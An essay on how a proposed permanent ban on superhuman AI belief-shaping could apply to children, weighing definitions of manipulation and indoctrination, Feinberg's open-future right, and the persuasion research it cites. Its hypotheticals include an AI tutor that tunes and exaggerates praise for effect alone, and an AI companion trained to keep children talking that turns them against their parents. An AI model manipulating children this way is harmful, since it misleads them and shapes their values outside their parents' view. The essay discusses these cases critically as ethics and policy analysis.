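# Education and child-rearing under a ban on superhuman belief-shaping

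## What would a ban on superhuman belief-shaping forbid, and why are children a hard case?

Superhuman belief-shaping means changing what people believe or value more effectively than any human persuader, teacher or propagandist can. Some researchers, lawyers and campaigners who think about a world with very capable AI want to protect people from it permanently. They usually propose a right against manipulation, which roughly means influence that bypasses or misuses a person's judgment. This right is easiest to state for adults, who already have beliefs and values and can agree or refuse to have them changed. Children, however, inevitably get their first beliefs and values from other people. AI tutors, which teach a child over many sessions and adapt to that child, and AI companions, which a child talks to as a friend or a character, increasingly shape those beliefs and values too.

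### The proposals

The wording closest to a permanent ban is in a draft titled "Principles for Human Dignity in the Age of AI". *Human Dignity* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2025) prints the draft's twelve principles in full and reviews them point by point. Under the second, "Mental Integrity", the human mind is to stay "inviolate from non-consensual alteration or manipulation of thoughts, memories, or mental processes". Under the third, "Epistemic Integrity", AI systems "must not distort reality or manipulate understanding through deceptive means".

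The draft began at a workshop in May 2025, where the AI researcher David Dalrymple suggested a simple set of protected rights and participants in a session developed the ideas. Cotton-Barratt then got the language model Claude to write much of the text, set it aside for several months, and published it in December, but declined to present it as his manifesto.

Lawyers have approached the same problem through existing rights. Cass Sunstein, in *Manipulation* (2025), devotes a chapter to "The Right Not To Be Manipulated". In Next Big Idea Club's *You're Being Manipulated*, he objects that societies protect people from fraud and deception but have no such legal safeguard against manipulation. Inyoung Cheong (2024), in *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy*, starts from freedom of thought, a right that Cheong believes lawyers too often treat as a mere declaration. Cheong is less hopeful than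 the others. Cheong thinks eliminating AI manipulation entirely is unrealistic and recommends ongoing human oversight instead, with review boards like those that vet research on human subjects.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a broader political text, does mention children. Its more than 900 signatories, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon, want to stop companies from exploiting children through AI interactions that create "emotional attachment or leverage". Under the heading "Right to Grow", they would also forbid AI companies to stunt children's development or deprive them of essential experiences. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement of shared principles on AI* (2026), 77% of Americans polled backed the clause on exploitation, more than backed any other principle except human control of AI.

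But these duties fall on companies, and they concern attachment and wellbeing. Neither the declaration nor Cotton-Barratt's twelve principles settle what a child may learn to believe, or from whom. The principles include education as a right of access to knowledge, and the review's only remark about children is that the draft leaves out a right to have them.

### Why people want a floor, and want it early

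Part of the worry is that persuasion already has a large market. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts yearly spending on propaganda at perhaps ten billion dollars and on digital advertising at hundreds of billions, so anyone who makes persuasion cheaper or stronger has buyers. Advertisers also get quick feedback on what works. People might defend themselves by growing more stubborn and more suspicious of every argument, which would keep out some falsehoods but also some good arguments.

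The other part is that early changes might stick. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the philosopher William MacAskill's summary of a longer paper, describes how this could happen once there is AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Rulers could write a constitution, train an AGI to enforce it, and store copies of the AGI in many places. They could then reload the original from time to time to check that its successors have not drifted. Such an institution could run indefinitely. MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen, but he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion, a rapid run-up in AI capability, starts within ten years at more than one in three.

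Children come into this argument directly. Values have changed through history partly because each generation failed to inherit its parents' values intact. MacAskill thinks that with enough technology people could probably choose the preferences of their biological offspring, and that values could then persist through "perfect transmission from one generation to the next". If that is right, upbringing is one of the main places where lock-in would either take hold or fail. (Lock-in is a state in which values or institutions become so stable that later people can hardly change them.)

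The same machinery could enforce a ban on belief-shaping, so the ban could be literally permanent. That permanence is also a reason for care. Cotton-Barratt worries that if some interest captured the systems that protect people's beliefs, there might be no good way to escape. A badly drafted clause on children could also be permanent.

Cotton-Barratt gives a separate reason for acting soon. People who felt sure today that a minimum was safe would have less to fear from one another and could cooperate better during the transition. If the principles matter, future people will probably recognise this and secure them, but that would be too late to help with the transition. A short list of minimum rights also takes little to uphold, and it leaves the large questions about the future to later and, with luck, wiser people. Groups that argue about almost everything might sign it. The plan is attractive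 for adults but harder to apply to children, because how to bring them up is one of the things those groups argue about.

### How strong is "superhuman"?

The word "superpersuasion" covers a wide range of abilities, which the blog essay *Levels of superpersuasion* ranks from weakest to strongest. The lowest level is a system that persuades less well than a reasonably good salesman. The next two are ordinary human skill and the skill of a charismatic leader who can get people to devote their lives to a cause. The fourth, "hypnotic" persuasion, means either tailoring such a leader's skill to each of a great many people at once or using some stranger method that gets people to act far out of character. The highest level is arbitrary control, where a noise from the machine makes your arm move an inch to the left.

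According to the essay, persuasive power beyond that of the mass-tailored leader would be surprising. A system that can only exchange text or sound has a narrow channel, and more intelligence does not widen it. Human persuasion also often depends on what the persuader can give, such as money, status or company. A mother can get her grown child to send flowers on Mother's Day, but someone whom a chatbot berates can close the laptop. These are good points about adults, but they may apply less to a small child, who has fewer settled wants for a persuader to overcome and may forget that the friendly voice is a program.

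AI can already persuade somewhat better than the best humans, at least in text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and human persuaders argued for British policy positions in chats with survey participants. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinion by 8.3 percentage points relative to a neutral conversation, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI average. The advantage seems to have come from the quantity of text. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over specially coached debaters disappeared. Of an initial 12.9-point shift in opinion, 1.9 points remained after five to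 ten months.

A ban could define what it forbids by method or by strength, and this result makes both choices awkward. A ban on manipulative methods might miss a system that persuades by making many checkable claims, since that looks much like argument (although Hackenburg and colleagues also found that participants could hardly tell the false claims from the true ones). A ban based on strength would cover that system, but it would also cover a tutor that teaches fractions better than any human teacher, because the tutor also changes beliefs with superhuman skill. It would also rule out superhuman moral argument, which could be a real loss. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill think it very likely that AI will eventually reason about ethics better than any human can, and raise considerations that people might never have thought of.

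### The adult in the wording

Cotton-Barratt's draft, like Sunstein and Cheong, defines forbidden influence by its method. A test of method requires a person whose judgment the method could bypass, and the drafters assume such a person without saying so. *Human Dignity* forbids "non-consensual" alteration. Cheong counts an influence as manipulation when, among other things, the user lacks full awareness or informed consent. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a paper on training values into a language model, includes a rule that people may influence one another only through "evidence, demonstration, well-reasoned argument", and another that protects people's capacity to form "their own well-reasoned beliefs". Even *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025), which names minors in its list of risks, describes the danger as sustained persuasion that "could impair informed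 consent", which assumes that minors have some capacity to consent.

A four-year-old cannot weigh the evidence for brushing teeth, a baby cannot choose whether to grow up speaking English or Polish, and parents rarely teach toddlers honesty by argument. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* lists "undisclosed nudging toward conclusions" as a violation, but good nursery schools do this too. Cheong is troubled that chatbots can influence an adult's thoughts "before they are fully formed". Nearly all of a young child's thoughts are still forming, and adults are expected to help shape them.

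The Human Dignity draft seems to account for children's inability to consent in its principle on bodily integrity but not in its principle on mental integrity. The bodily principle, which comes first, requires free and informed consent only "where this may reasonably be sought", which leaves room for vaccinating an infant. The mental principle has no such proviso, but adding one would exempt nearly everything that happens to a young mind.

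### Between a literal ban and a blanket exemption

A newborn has no views about God, money or other people's rights, and no habit of checking what it hears. Somebody has to supply these. A person who grew up without any language or values would not be freer, because they would have nothing to choose with. Saying nothing does not prevent influence either. Parents who never mention religion raise a child who sees it as a strange thing that other people do, and a child whom adults leave alone will learn from other children and from screens. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* accepts part of this when it counts depriving a child of essential experiences as a harm in itself. Formative influence, the kind that helps create a child's first beliefs, values and habits of reasoning, is therefore unavoidable, and at the start all of it happens without consent.

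Read literally, the principle of mental integrity forbids upbringing, which surely no drafter intended. Unlike the principle on epistemic integrity, it is not limited to AI systems, so a bedtime prayer and a lesson about not hitting your sister would both count as altering a child's mind without consent.

General Comment 25, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's 2021 guidance to governments on children's rights in the digital environment, has much the same problem. It says governments should ensure that automated systems are "not used to affect or influence children's behaviour or emotions". A tutoring program that gets a discouraged child to try one more problem does that. The document also asks governments to support "age-appropriate and empowering digital content", and it is hard to see how content could empower a child without influencing the child. The Committee was probably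 thinking of emotional profiling and of the commercial and political interests it mentions nearby, but it did not limit its sentence on automated systems to these.

A ban that applied only to AI would allow bedtime prayers but would not exempt an AI tutor. It would also leave open how to treat a parent who tells the tutor to make the family's creed feel beyond question, since that parent is raising a child, but by superhuman means.

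The opposite course is to exempt upbringing altogether. Until a child reached a set age, whoever was responsible for them could shape their mind with any tools they liked. Existing practice supports an exemption, since parents already have wide latitude and few people would want officials supervising family life. But that latitude developed when parents had only human powers of persuasion. If the tools become much stronger than that, the exemption would let people use them freely on the most impressionable minds, and the right to protection would begin too late. Worse, an adult who came out of such a childhood with immovable convictions would then have full protection against anyone who tried to change those convictions, so the ban would protect the results of what it was meant to prevent.

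A cutoff at the age of majority is arbitrary in any case. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we turn to AI systems* objects to a child-only mandate in this field because the vulnerabilities do not disappear at that age.

Parents could perhaps consent on the child's behalf, but this is harder to justify than consent to surgery, because parents and surgeons mostly agree about what health is, and there is no such agreement about how to live. The parent giving consent would also often be the person whose influence is in question. Communities raise a similar problem. The last of the twelve principles lets "every person and community" choose how much technology to live with. Where a person's choice clashes with their community's, Cotton-Barratt supposes that some people will have to leave, which a seven-year-old can't do.

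A workable rule has to lie between the ban and the exemption, and finding it means answering three questions. What can a right against manipulation mean for someone whose beliefs and values are still forming? Who may decide what goes into an upbringing, when parents, governments and the child all have some claim? How does an AI's influence on a child compare with that of parents and schools? The last question can be answered partly by measurement, and the answer could make the problem milder or much worse. The fading that Hackenburg and colleagues saw came after single conversations of about fifteen minutes, so it is a poor guide to what happens when a child talks to the same system every day for ten years.

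## Can a child be manipulated before having settled beliefs and values?

Suppose a four-year-old, Nora, hits her little brother when he takes her toys. Her father wants her to stop, so whenever she gets through a quarrel without hitting, he immediately tells her how gentle she was. After some weeks, the hitting mostly stops. Now suppose the family gives the job to an AI tutor instead. From months of recordings of Nora, the tutor has computed which words of praise, in which voice and how many seconds after a quarrel, most reduce the chance that she hits next time, and its praise ends the hitting in three days.

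Most people would find the father's praise ordinary and the tutor's a little creepy. An account of the right against manipulation ought to explain the difference or show that there isn't one. The usual definitions of manipulation do this rather badly, mostly because they assume an adult, as do the proposals for a ban.

### Getting round reason

On one common definition, a manipulator bypasses the other person's reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives subliminal advertising, hypnosis and behavioural conditioning as the clearest cases, assuming they work as well as people popularly suppose. Praising a child each time she behaves well is conditioning. Read strictly, then, the definition makes Nora's father a clearer case of a manipulator than a man who sulks until his wife gives in, because the wife still uses her own reasoning.

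A looser reading, which counts every non-rational influence as manipulation, is far too broad. It would include dressing up for a job interview. It would also include asking someone to imagine being treated the same way, as a parent does by asking a child, "How would you like it if he hit you?"

Several philosophers have therefore given up on "bypassing" and ask whether an influence damages a person's response to reasons. Jason Hanna counts non-rational influence as manipulation if it makes someone's deliberation worse. Neither the father nor the tutor meets that definition, since there are good reasons not to hit people. Massimo Renzo also counts it as manipulation to get someone to do the right thing for the wrong reason. Nora may have stopped because she likes praise and not because her brother cries. Her father presumably hopes that she will start for the praise and later act for the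 right reason, and it would bother him to learn that she was gentle only when somebody was watching. A program that measured only the number of hits would not detect which reason she acted on.

Michael Klenk says a manipulator influences people without caring whether the method shows them any reason to do what the manipulator wants. This definition separates Nora's father from the hit-counting program without requiring the program to have bad intentions. But the distinction depends on the goal the builders gave the program. If that goal had been to make Nora care about her brother, and the program had achieved it by showing her how he felt, it would not count as a manipulator, however powerful it was.

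### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who write about manipulation online, define it as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. They think it takes away people's authorship of their decisions. If a friend is tempting you to drink, for example, you can weigh that fact only if you know it. The usual objection is that plenty of manipulation happens in the open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips. Susser and colleagues answer that an open guilt trip isn't manipulation. In their view, it is coercion if the target couldn't resist, and otherwise the target gave in to a bad reason.

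Almost everything about an upbringing escapes a four-year-old's notice. When Nora's father praises her, she hears that he is pleased. She doesn't know he read somewhere that prompt, specific praise works better than scolding, and she couldn't follow the explanation. If influence were manipulative whenever the child was unaware of how it worked, parents would manipulate their young children constantly, then gradually stop as the children grew up, without changing anything they did. Susser and colleagues avoid this by requiring that somebody intend the influence to be hidden. Nora's father doesn't intend to hide his method and would happily tell her about it when she is older. But a company that publishes its tutor's whole method on a website can use the same defence, even though publishing it would make no difference to Nora.

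Their point about assumptions is more useful here. Nobody sees all the causes of their own choices, but people manage because they can usually guess why something is in front of them. A smoker who finds a frightening picture on a cigarette packet knows roughly who put it there and why. Hidden influence makes such guesses unreliable. Nora assumes that someone who sounds proud of her is proud of her. She is right about her father but probably wrong about the tutor, which uses a proud voice because that voice scored best. Her father may not know why one phrase worked better than a hundred others either, in which case the influence is also hidden from the adult who is supposed to be looking out for her.

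### Leading someone astray

Robert Noggle's definition of manipulation, in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), is the most influential one, according to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a paper critical of it. Noggle defines manipulation as trying to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from their ideal conditions, as the manipulator understands those conditions. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the matter at hand, desires should fit what the person thinks there is reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it. Noggle uses the manipulator's view of the ideals partly to keep manipulation parallel to lying, which depends on what the speaker believes and not on what is true. Using that view also means that people can tell when they are manipulating, which they would need to know to obey a rule against it.

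On Noggle's account, the method hardly matters. B. F. Skinner's students supposedly trained him to lecture from the hallway by paying attention only when he stepped towards the door. Noggle counts that as manipulation, whereas a psychologist who uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with what the patient thinks best is giving therapy. Nora's father thinks that ideally she wouldn't want to hit, so he isn't manipulating her, and neither is a tutor that follows his ideals.

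The father is still manipulating his daughter, on Noggle's account, if he tells her that Father Christmas is keeping a list or that she is the gentlest girl in the whole world, because he is trying to make her believe something he thinks is false. Noggle counts this as manipulation even in a good cause, though he leaves open the possibility that benevolent manipulation is sometimes permissible. So a child can be manipulated long before having settled values. Manipulation requires only some beliefs to falsify or some fears to inflate, and a four-year-old has plenty of both. The tutor may well be worse than the father in this respect, because a program that selects for effect alone will exaggerate its praise if that works better than accurate praise.

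This definition works less well for values. The psychologist's patient already has a view about what there is reason to do, and the therapy serves that view. Nora has hardly any view about hitting, so her father supplies both the standard and the desire meant to fit it. He therefore can't manipulate her by teaching her anything he sincerely believes. Noggle accepts this kind of result for adults. He holds that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear does wrong, perhaps worse than a manipulator does, but doesn't manipulate. In a law about children, the same result would be a large loophole. A parent who had a tutor put the family's creed beyond question would not count as manipulating the child, as long as the parent was also certain of the creed.

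Some philosophers add that manipulation can consist of pressure that falls short of coercion, such as threatening to withdraw a friendship. Praise carries a little of this pressure, since a child who gets approval for being gentle learns that approval can stop. Nora also can't replace her father the way an adult can often replace a friend. This is a reason to worry about a parent who won't speak to a child for a day, and about an AI companion that becomes unfriendly when the child disagrees with it, but there is much less reason to worry about ordinary praise.

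### Rousseau's tutor

In writing about free will, philosophers also use "manipulation" to mean reprogramming all or most of a person's mind, a much bigger change than nagging or flattery produces. Upbringing uses everyday methods but shapes almost as much of the mind. Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagined the extreme case in *Emile* (1762), a treatise on education that follows a fictional boy and his tutor.

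Rousseau's tutor seldom gives Emile an order. He arranges the boy's surroundings so that Emile, doing what he likes, learns what the tutor wants him to learn. For a lesson on property, they plant beans, and Emile waters them every day and grows proud of them. Then the gardener rips them out, because planting them had ruined the melons he had already sown there. Rousseau also describes a boy who insisted on going out whenever he pleased. Rousseau let him go alone, but first asked the neighbours to make remarks as he passed and a friend to follow at a distance. Rousseau advises that the pupil should always believe he is in charge while the tutor really is, because no subjection is as complete as one that looks like freedom.

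By Susser and colleagues' definition, the tutor manipulates Emile all day for about twenty years. Noggle would object to the staged deceptions but perhaps to little else, since the tutor sincerely wants Emile to judge well. Noggle also sets aside cases where someone changes only a person's circumstances, and compares the difference between acting on circumstances and acting on the person to that between herding cattle and riding a horse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a good objection: Iago drops a handkerchief where it will mislead Othello, which changes only Othello's surroundings but is surely manipulation. The distinction seems even weaker for a child, because an adult brings existing preferences to an arranged situation, whereas Emile gets many of his preferences from the arrangement.

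The tutor in Rousseau's *Emile* had to devote himself to one pupil and rely on neighbours to act parts. An AI that chose a child's stories and games and answered the child's questions would need much less help. *Emile* also shows why asking the pupil later may not tell us much about whether he was manipulated. As a young man, Emile learns what his tutor has done for him and begs him to keep his authority. That could mean that the upbringing was good, or only that it succeeded in making him approve of it.

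### Habits before reasons

Rousseau thought it a mistake to reason with small children, because reason is what education is supposed to produce. The philosopher of education R. S. Peters found a paradox here, which Sariyya Abdullayeva's *Educating for Autonomy* (2020) sets out in detail. Adults want children to grow up to act rationally, intelligently and with some spontaneity. But Peters, drawing on psychologists such as Jean Piaget, thought that giving young children reasons for rules has very little effect, because they see rules as fixed and external. He concluded that children must "enter the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition", but those habits might stunt the reasoning they are meant to prepare children for.

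Peters answers that not all habits are mindless. Someone who takes off their shoes at the front door does it automatically, but can still explain that it keeps the floor clean and can make an exception when the house is on fire. If Nora learns gentleness this way, she will work out that biting is also forbidden and that play-fighting with her cousin is fine. If she has only been drilled, she may stop hitting but start kicking. This suggests testing the AI tutor by seeing how Nora behaves in situations it never trained her for. The tutor might even teach her better than her father does, since he is often tired.

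Abdullayeva objects that Peters has explained only half of autonomy. Intelligent habits might make Nora competent at thinking, but they don't make her values her own. A man brainwashed into wanting an expensive car can still save up for it and compare prices intelligently.

It is hard to see how a child's first values could be her own, if that means she chose them. Michael Garnett argues in *Freedom and Indoctrination* (2015) that a choice based on no desire, value or reason would be a sort of mental spasm, not a free choice, so every real choice draws on motives the person already has. Those motives came either from outside or from earlier choices, which drew on still earlier motives. Since nobody has made infinitely many choices, the chain must end in motives the person didn't choose.

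Noggle took up this regress in a 2005 chapter, *Autonomy and the Paradox of Self-Creation*. He argues, roughly, that we should stop requiring a self to be self-made from the start. A finite self has to begin somewhere, and its first values belong to it because there was no earlier self for them to be foreign to. This seems right as far as it goes, but it also implies that values a fanatic or an AI put into Nora at the start would be just as much hers as the ones her father gave her.

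Agnes Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, offers a solution that suits older children better. A person's new values can depend on the values she is trying to acquire rather than the ones she already has. A teenager, for example, may work at understanding music that she doesn't yet enjoy. Perhaps a four-year-old who wants to be a good big sister, without quite knowing what that involves, is already doing a little of this, but somebody had to make the role look attractive to her.

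The regress shows that other people must supply a child's first values, but not that they may supply whatever they like by any method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a packed train, where everyone bumps into everyone, but a man still isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door.

### Judging an upbringing by the adult

If nobody chooses their first values, it may be better to judge those values by what they lead to. Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers do this in *Moral Responsibility, Authenticity, and Education* (2008). For them, a child's first values are authentic if neither the values nor the way the child acquired them prevents the child from becoming a morally responsible agent. Such an agent can control, understand and deliberate about their actions. An upbringing fails this test if, for instance, it instils a desire so strong that the child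 can never resist it.

Nora's father easily passes this test. The AI tutor passes too, unless its praise works so well that Nora can't raise a hand even to push away an attacker. The test has the advantages of not requiring a small child's consent and not condemning a method just for being effective. But it is easy to pass. People hold adult racists responsible even when they learned their racism at home, so a racist upbringing can pass too.

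A thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele, which Garnett discusses, shows how much Haji and Cuypers's standard could allow. Diana, a supremely intelligent being in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She assembles a zygote atom by atom, knowing that it will grow into Ernie, a man with ideal self-control who will decide on rational grounds to do what brings the event about. Garnett thinks it may be fair to praise and blame Ernie. If so, Diana seems to meet the standard, although something has clearly gone wrong in Ernie's life.

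According to Garnett, the problem is that Ernie is subject to someone else's will. A person is not subject to another's will if they can understand what the other intends and by what means, and would not reject it if they knew. Their acceptance must also not result from subjection to anyone else's will. If any of these conditions fails, they are subject to the other's will to some degree. The degree is greater the more strongly they would reject the influence, the more it raises the probability of the intended act, and the more specific the intention is. For example, making someone stay in a room is more controlling than making them stay in the country.

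Garnett admits that children are subject to other people's wills and calls this justified paternalism when it serves the children's interests. He is concerned with how long the control lasts. A parent who makes a child put her shoes on controls her for a moment, but one who gives her an aversion to throwing food controls her behaviour at table for decades. Garnett compares two imaginary schools, Indoctrination High, where teachers instil beliefs that no evidence can change, and Enlightened College, where they teach provisionally and want pupils to believe whatever turns out to be true. Enlightened College's graduates are freer of their old teachers' control because the teachers' aim is less specific and they can't predict what their pupils will end up believing.

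This explains the case of Nora quite well. As an adult she is unlikely to resent having learned not to hit, and not hitting people leaves nearly all of her choices open. Even if the tutor makes that result almost certain, it has taken very little from her. If the tutor had instead made it just as certain that she would vote for a particular party at thirty and never leave her home town, that certainty would be most of what was wrong. People may find the tutor's praise creepy because they can see what else the same method could teach.

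Garnett also argues that human indoctrinators have to close their pupils' minds because they can't foresee what an open mind will conclude. Diana can leave Ernie free to revise his attitudes because she knows how he will revise them. An AI that could predict a child that well could bring up an adult who listened to evidence and sometimes changed her mind, but still ended up with the beliefs and values someone had planned. A ban that relied on a test for closed-mindedness would miss this. An AI tutor that stayed with a child for years wouldn't need thirty-year predictions, which sound far-fetched, because it could keep adjusting its teaching.

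Garnett's condition about acceptance still leads back to the regress, because if all of Nora's standards came from her father, it is unclear what in her could accept or reject his influence independently of him. Garnett also requires the test to give a determinate answer when applied repeatedly, and it may not do so for a small child. Probability and specificity avoid that difficulty.

His account also requires that the child be subject to somebody's will. Suppose a company trains an AI companion only to keep children talking, and the children come to despise their parents, which nobody intended. They have been badly influenced, but it is hard to say whose will they are subject to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one suggestion, which is to trace the manipulation to designers who took too little care over how their system would influence people.

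### If free will is a confused idea

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that anyone will find a precise definition of manipulation, because he thinks the everyday notion rests on a mistake. People picture their choices as starting in an inner will that nothing else causes. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the act back to Bob's will and say that Bob manipulated Ahmed. But every choice has earlier causes, so the tracing has no proper stopping point. Byrnes adds that the choice of word partly reflects approval, since people call an influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't.

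Byrnes considers several possible repairs, each of which is harder to apply to children. One is to compare what people want after talking to an AI with what they would have wanted if it had done nothing. This is unsatisfactory even for adults, because plain facts can change what people want. For a child there is hardly a baseline, since without this influence Nora would have had some other influence. Another repair is to build an AI that doesn't care what people end up wanting. Byrnes replies that nobody explains a difficult idea well without caring whether the listener understands it, and that beliefs and desires are hard to separate. A tutor with no preference about whether Nora hit her brother would be no use for teaching her not to.

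A third fix is to let human judgment decide which influences are good. Byrnes fears that an AI with its own aims could slowly shift that judgment. A child's upbringing forms that judgment in the first place. Byrnes also expects that the better a system can predict people, the less the concept of manipulation will restrain it, because it will model them as one more part of the world that responds to causes.

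Byrnes calls his conclusion a guess, and parts of the concept of manipulation seem to hold up better than he allows. One reader replied that deception needs no theory of free will, because it only requires that one party say something false or misleading and that the other predictably believe it and act on it to the first party's benefit. Garnett's measures also still apply, since he designed them for a world in which every choice has causes. We can ask how far an upbringing has fixed what Nora will do at thirty without supposing that anything in her is uncaused. Haji and Cuypers's question about what she will be able to do as an adult still makes sense too, at least if the idea of responsibility does. But we can't sort influences by whether a choice "really" came from her, a test that was never much use for a four-year-old.

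A rule may not need a complete definition of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests asking which feature of an influence troubles people, and whether influence with that feature is wrong. Sunstein thinks a rough definition is enough for a legal right if it identifies the kinds of manipulation that governments should regulate. One feature that troubles people is that manipulators choose reasons for their effect, so a bad reason serves them as well as a good one. That is a fair complaint against an advertiser, but praise would probably have taught Nora to hit her brother about as well as it taught her not to, and the same is true of most methods available to parents of four-year-olds.

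## What could the right protect in a child?

If a rule can't sort influences on a four-year-old by their method, it may have to be defined by what it protects in the child. For adults, that is usually a settled will, which others may try to change by argument but not by tampering. Nora doesn't have one yet, but her upbringing will affect which lives she can choose from later, how easily she can change her mind, and whether she is glad as an adult to have been brought up that way. The rule could protect any of these.

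### Options for the adult she will become

In 1980 the American philosopher Joel Feinberg published an essay called *The Child's Right to an Open Future*, and people who write about what parents may do to their children have used the phrase ever since. Children and adults both have a right not to be beaten, but a right to choose one's religion or job is no use to someone too young to choose. Feinberg argued that children hold rights of the second kind in trust, which means that other people can violate them before the child is able to exercise them. For example, cutting off a two-month-old baby's legs would violate the baby's right to walk down the street, even though the baby can't walk yet.

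A right against manipulation could protect the adult the child will become, who should find the important choices still open. This basis for the right is attractive because it doesn't require the child to have a formed will.

Feinberg's main example was *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, a 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade, at thirteen or fourteen, although the state required attendance until sixteen. Chief Justice Burger worried that two more years of school would let the state influence the children's religion. Feinberg didn't quite say the court had decided wrongly, but he thought Burger showed little interest in what work the children might want to do. They could still become Amish farmers after leaving school at fourteen, but they would have great trouble becoming doctors.

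Joseph Millum's *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014) separates three readings of the right Feinberg proposed. The weakest requires only that adults let a child develop the capacity to choose, which hardly anyone disputes. A moderate reading also requires that she reach adulthood with a reasonable range of skills and options. The strongest requires that she have every option that an adult's rights would protect, as far as feasible. Feinberg sometimes wrote as if he meant the strongest, but it has odd results. Millum imagines a father who turns down a free baptism for his daughter from a sect that accepts only people baptised as infants. She can now never join, but it is hard to believe that he has violated her rights.

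Claudia Mills, another philosopher, made a deeper objection in 2003, which Lopez (2013) discusses at length in *The Nature of Indoctrination and Its Role in a Proper Education*. Mills thinks that no upbringing can be neutral between ways of life, and that trying to make it neutral can close off the lives it was supposed to keep open. For example, parents might take their son to a different place of worship every week so that he can choose among religions later. He would learn a lot about services but never find out what it is like to belong to a congregation, to know its songs by heart and have its older members ask after him when he is ill. Similarly, nobody can learn to play every instrument, and a child who learns the violin properly has to give up most of the others. For Mills, the important thing is whether the child has music in her life at all.

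Lopez finds much of this persuasive but doesn't think it makes open futures impossible. Mills herself says that futures are open to a greater or lesser degree, so one upbringing can be more open than another. A girl could grow up as a serious Catholic, have two close Muslim friends, and know an uncle who left the Church and still comes to Christmas dinner. She would get the depth Mills cares about and some idea of how to leave. The political theorist William Galston similarly objected that families can't help shaping their children. Murdoch (2014), in *Re-defining an Open Future*, replies that Feinberg expected parents to pass on their values and objected only when they left the grown child unable to choose.

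These replies save the moderate reading, but someone must then decide which options matter. Lopez thinks Feinberg listed the wrong things. No child is born to be a lawyer or a plumber, since those jobs haven't always existed. Children have vaguer leanings, such as towards arguing or fixing machines, and a boy who would have made a good engineer in Chicago might be just as happy working as an Amish blacksmith. That seems right for some children, but only if their community has enough different roles. It does little for a girl whose community doesn't let women preach or work metal.

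Millum objects that appealing to an "open future" can't settle such questions. Feinberg seemed to offer a way to derive children's rights from adults' rights, about which people mostly agree. But respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what she decides now, and a small child has no autonomous decisions to respect. Millum later concluded, in *No right to an open future* (2025), that no such distinct right exists, and that any sound claims made in its name follow from the child's interests or from other rights. I think this goes a little too far if it means that future choices put no limits on present acts. A man who hides a bomb in a school, timed to explode in fifteen years, wrongs pupils who haven't been born yet.

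Millum's more serious objection here is that an adult's rights don't stop other people from changing what she wants. A doctor, for example, may put her off whisky by explaining how it causes cancer. If changing an adult's preferences doesn't violate her rights, shaping them in childhood can't violate those rights in advance. Millum thinks hypnosis and brainwashing are wrong because of how they work or because they damage the capacity to choose, which brings back the problem of defining manipulation. An AI tutor could teach Nora calculus, Arabic and carpentry and keep every option open, while also making sure that she never wanted to leave her home town.

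Feinberg had a partial answer. He accepted that a child's good depends partly on interests her parents create, and he saw the regress of self-creation, but he thought every child starts with some tendencies of her own, such as being sociable or liking quiet. If parents work with these tendencies, the child contributes more to her own character every year. So the right may already be able to protect Nora's temperament. But temperament is a rough guide. Millum points out that a shy child often benefits from practice at meeting people, and that children need to learn morality whatever their inclinations.

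### Being able to change her mind

The rule could protect Nora's ability to notice that she was wrong. Her parents could then bring her up as a wholehearted Catholic or socialist, as long as she could later reconsider. This would avoid the problem of the boy with twelve religions. It would also cover beliefs and values directly, which protecting an open future doesn't. The idea has wide support. Standley (2025), in *On the Special Epistemic Obligations of the Educator*, writes that "we want to encourage students" to be open to revising their beliefs when the evidence requires it.

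Teaching that destroys this ability is usually called indoctrination. Philosophers have tried to define it by the teacher's method, the lesson's content, the teacher's intention or the result in the pupil. *Prohibition, Accommodation or Transformation* (Wareham, 2017), a thesis on faith schools, covers all four approaches.

Teaching method alone doesn't seem to distinguish indoctrination from other teaching. I. A. Snook imagined a head teacher who hears children reciting. He goes back to his desk if they are reciting the spelling of "enough" but worries if they are reciting "Long live the revolution", although the method is the same. Counting any teaching that bypasses a pupil's reason as indoctrination also has problems. Ranalli (2022) points out in *Indoctrination* that people can indoctrinate by teaching arguments, complete with rebuttals to the other side. Children also have to accept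 some principles of reasoning before they can debate anything.

The subject of a lesson, such as the revolution, doesn't determine whether the lesson is indoctrination. If indoctrination meant teaching an ideology, ordinary civics lessons would count too, because they promote democracy. If only bad ideologies counted, people would disagree about which those are. A teacher can also explain the five pillars of Islam without wanting anyone to become a Muslim.

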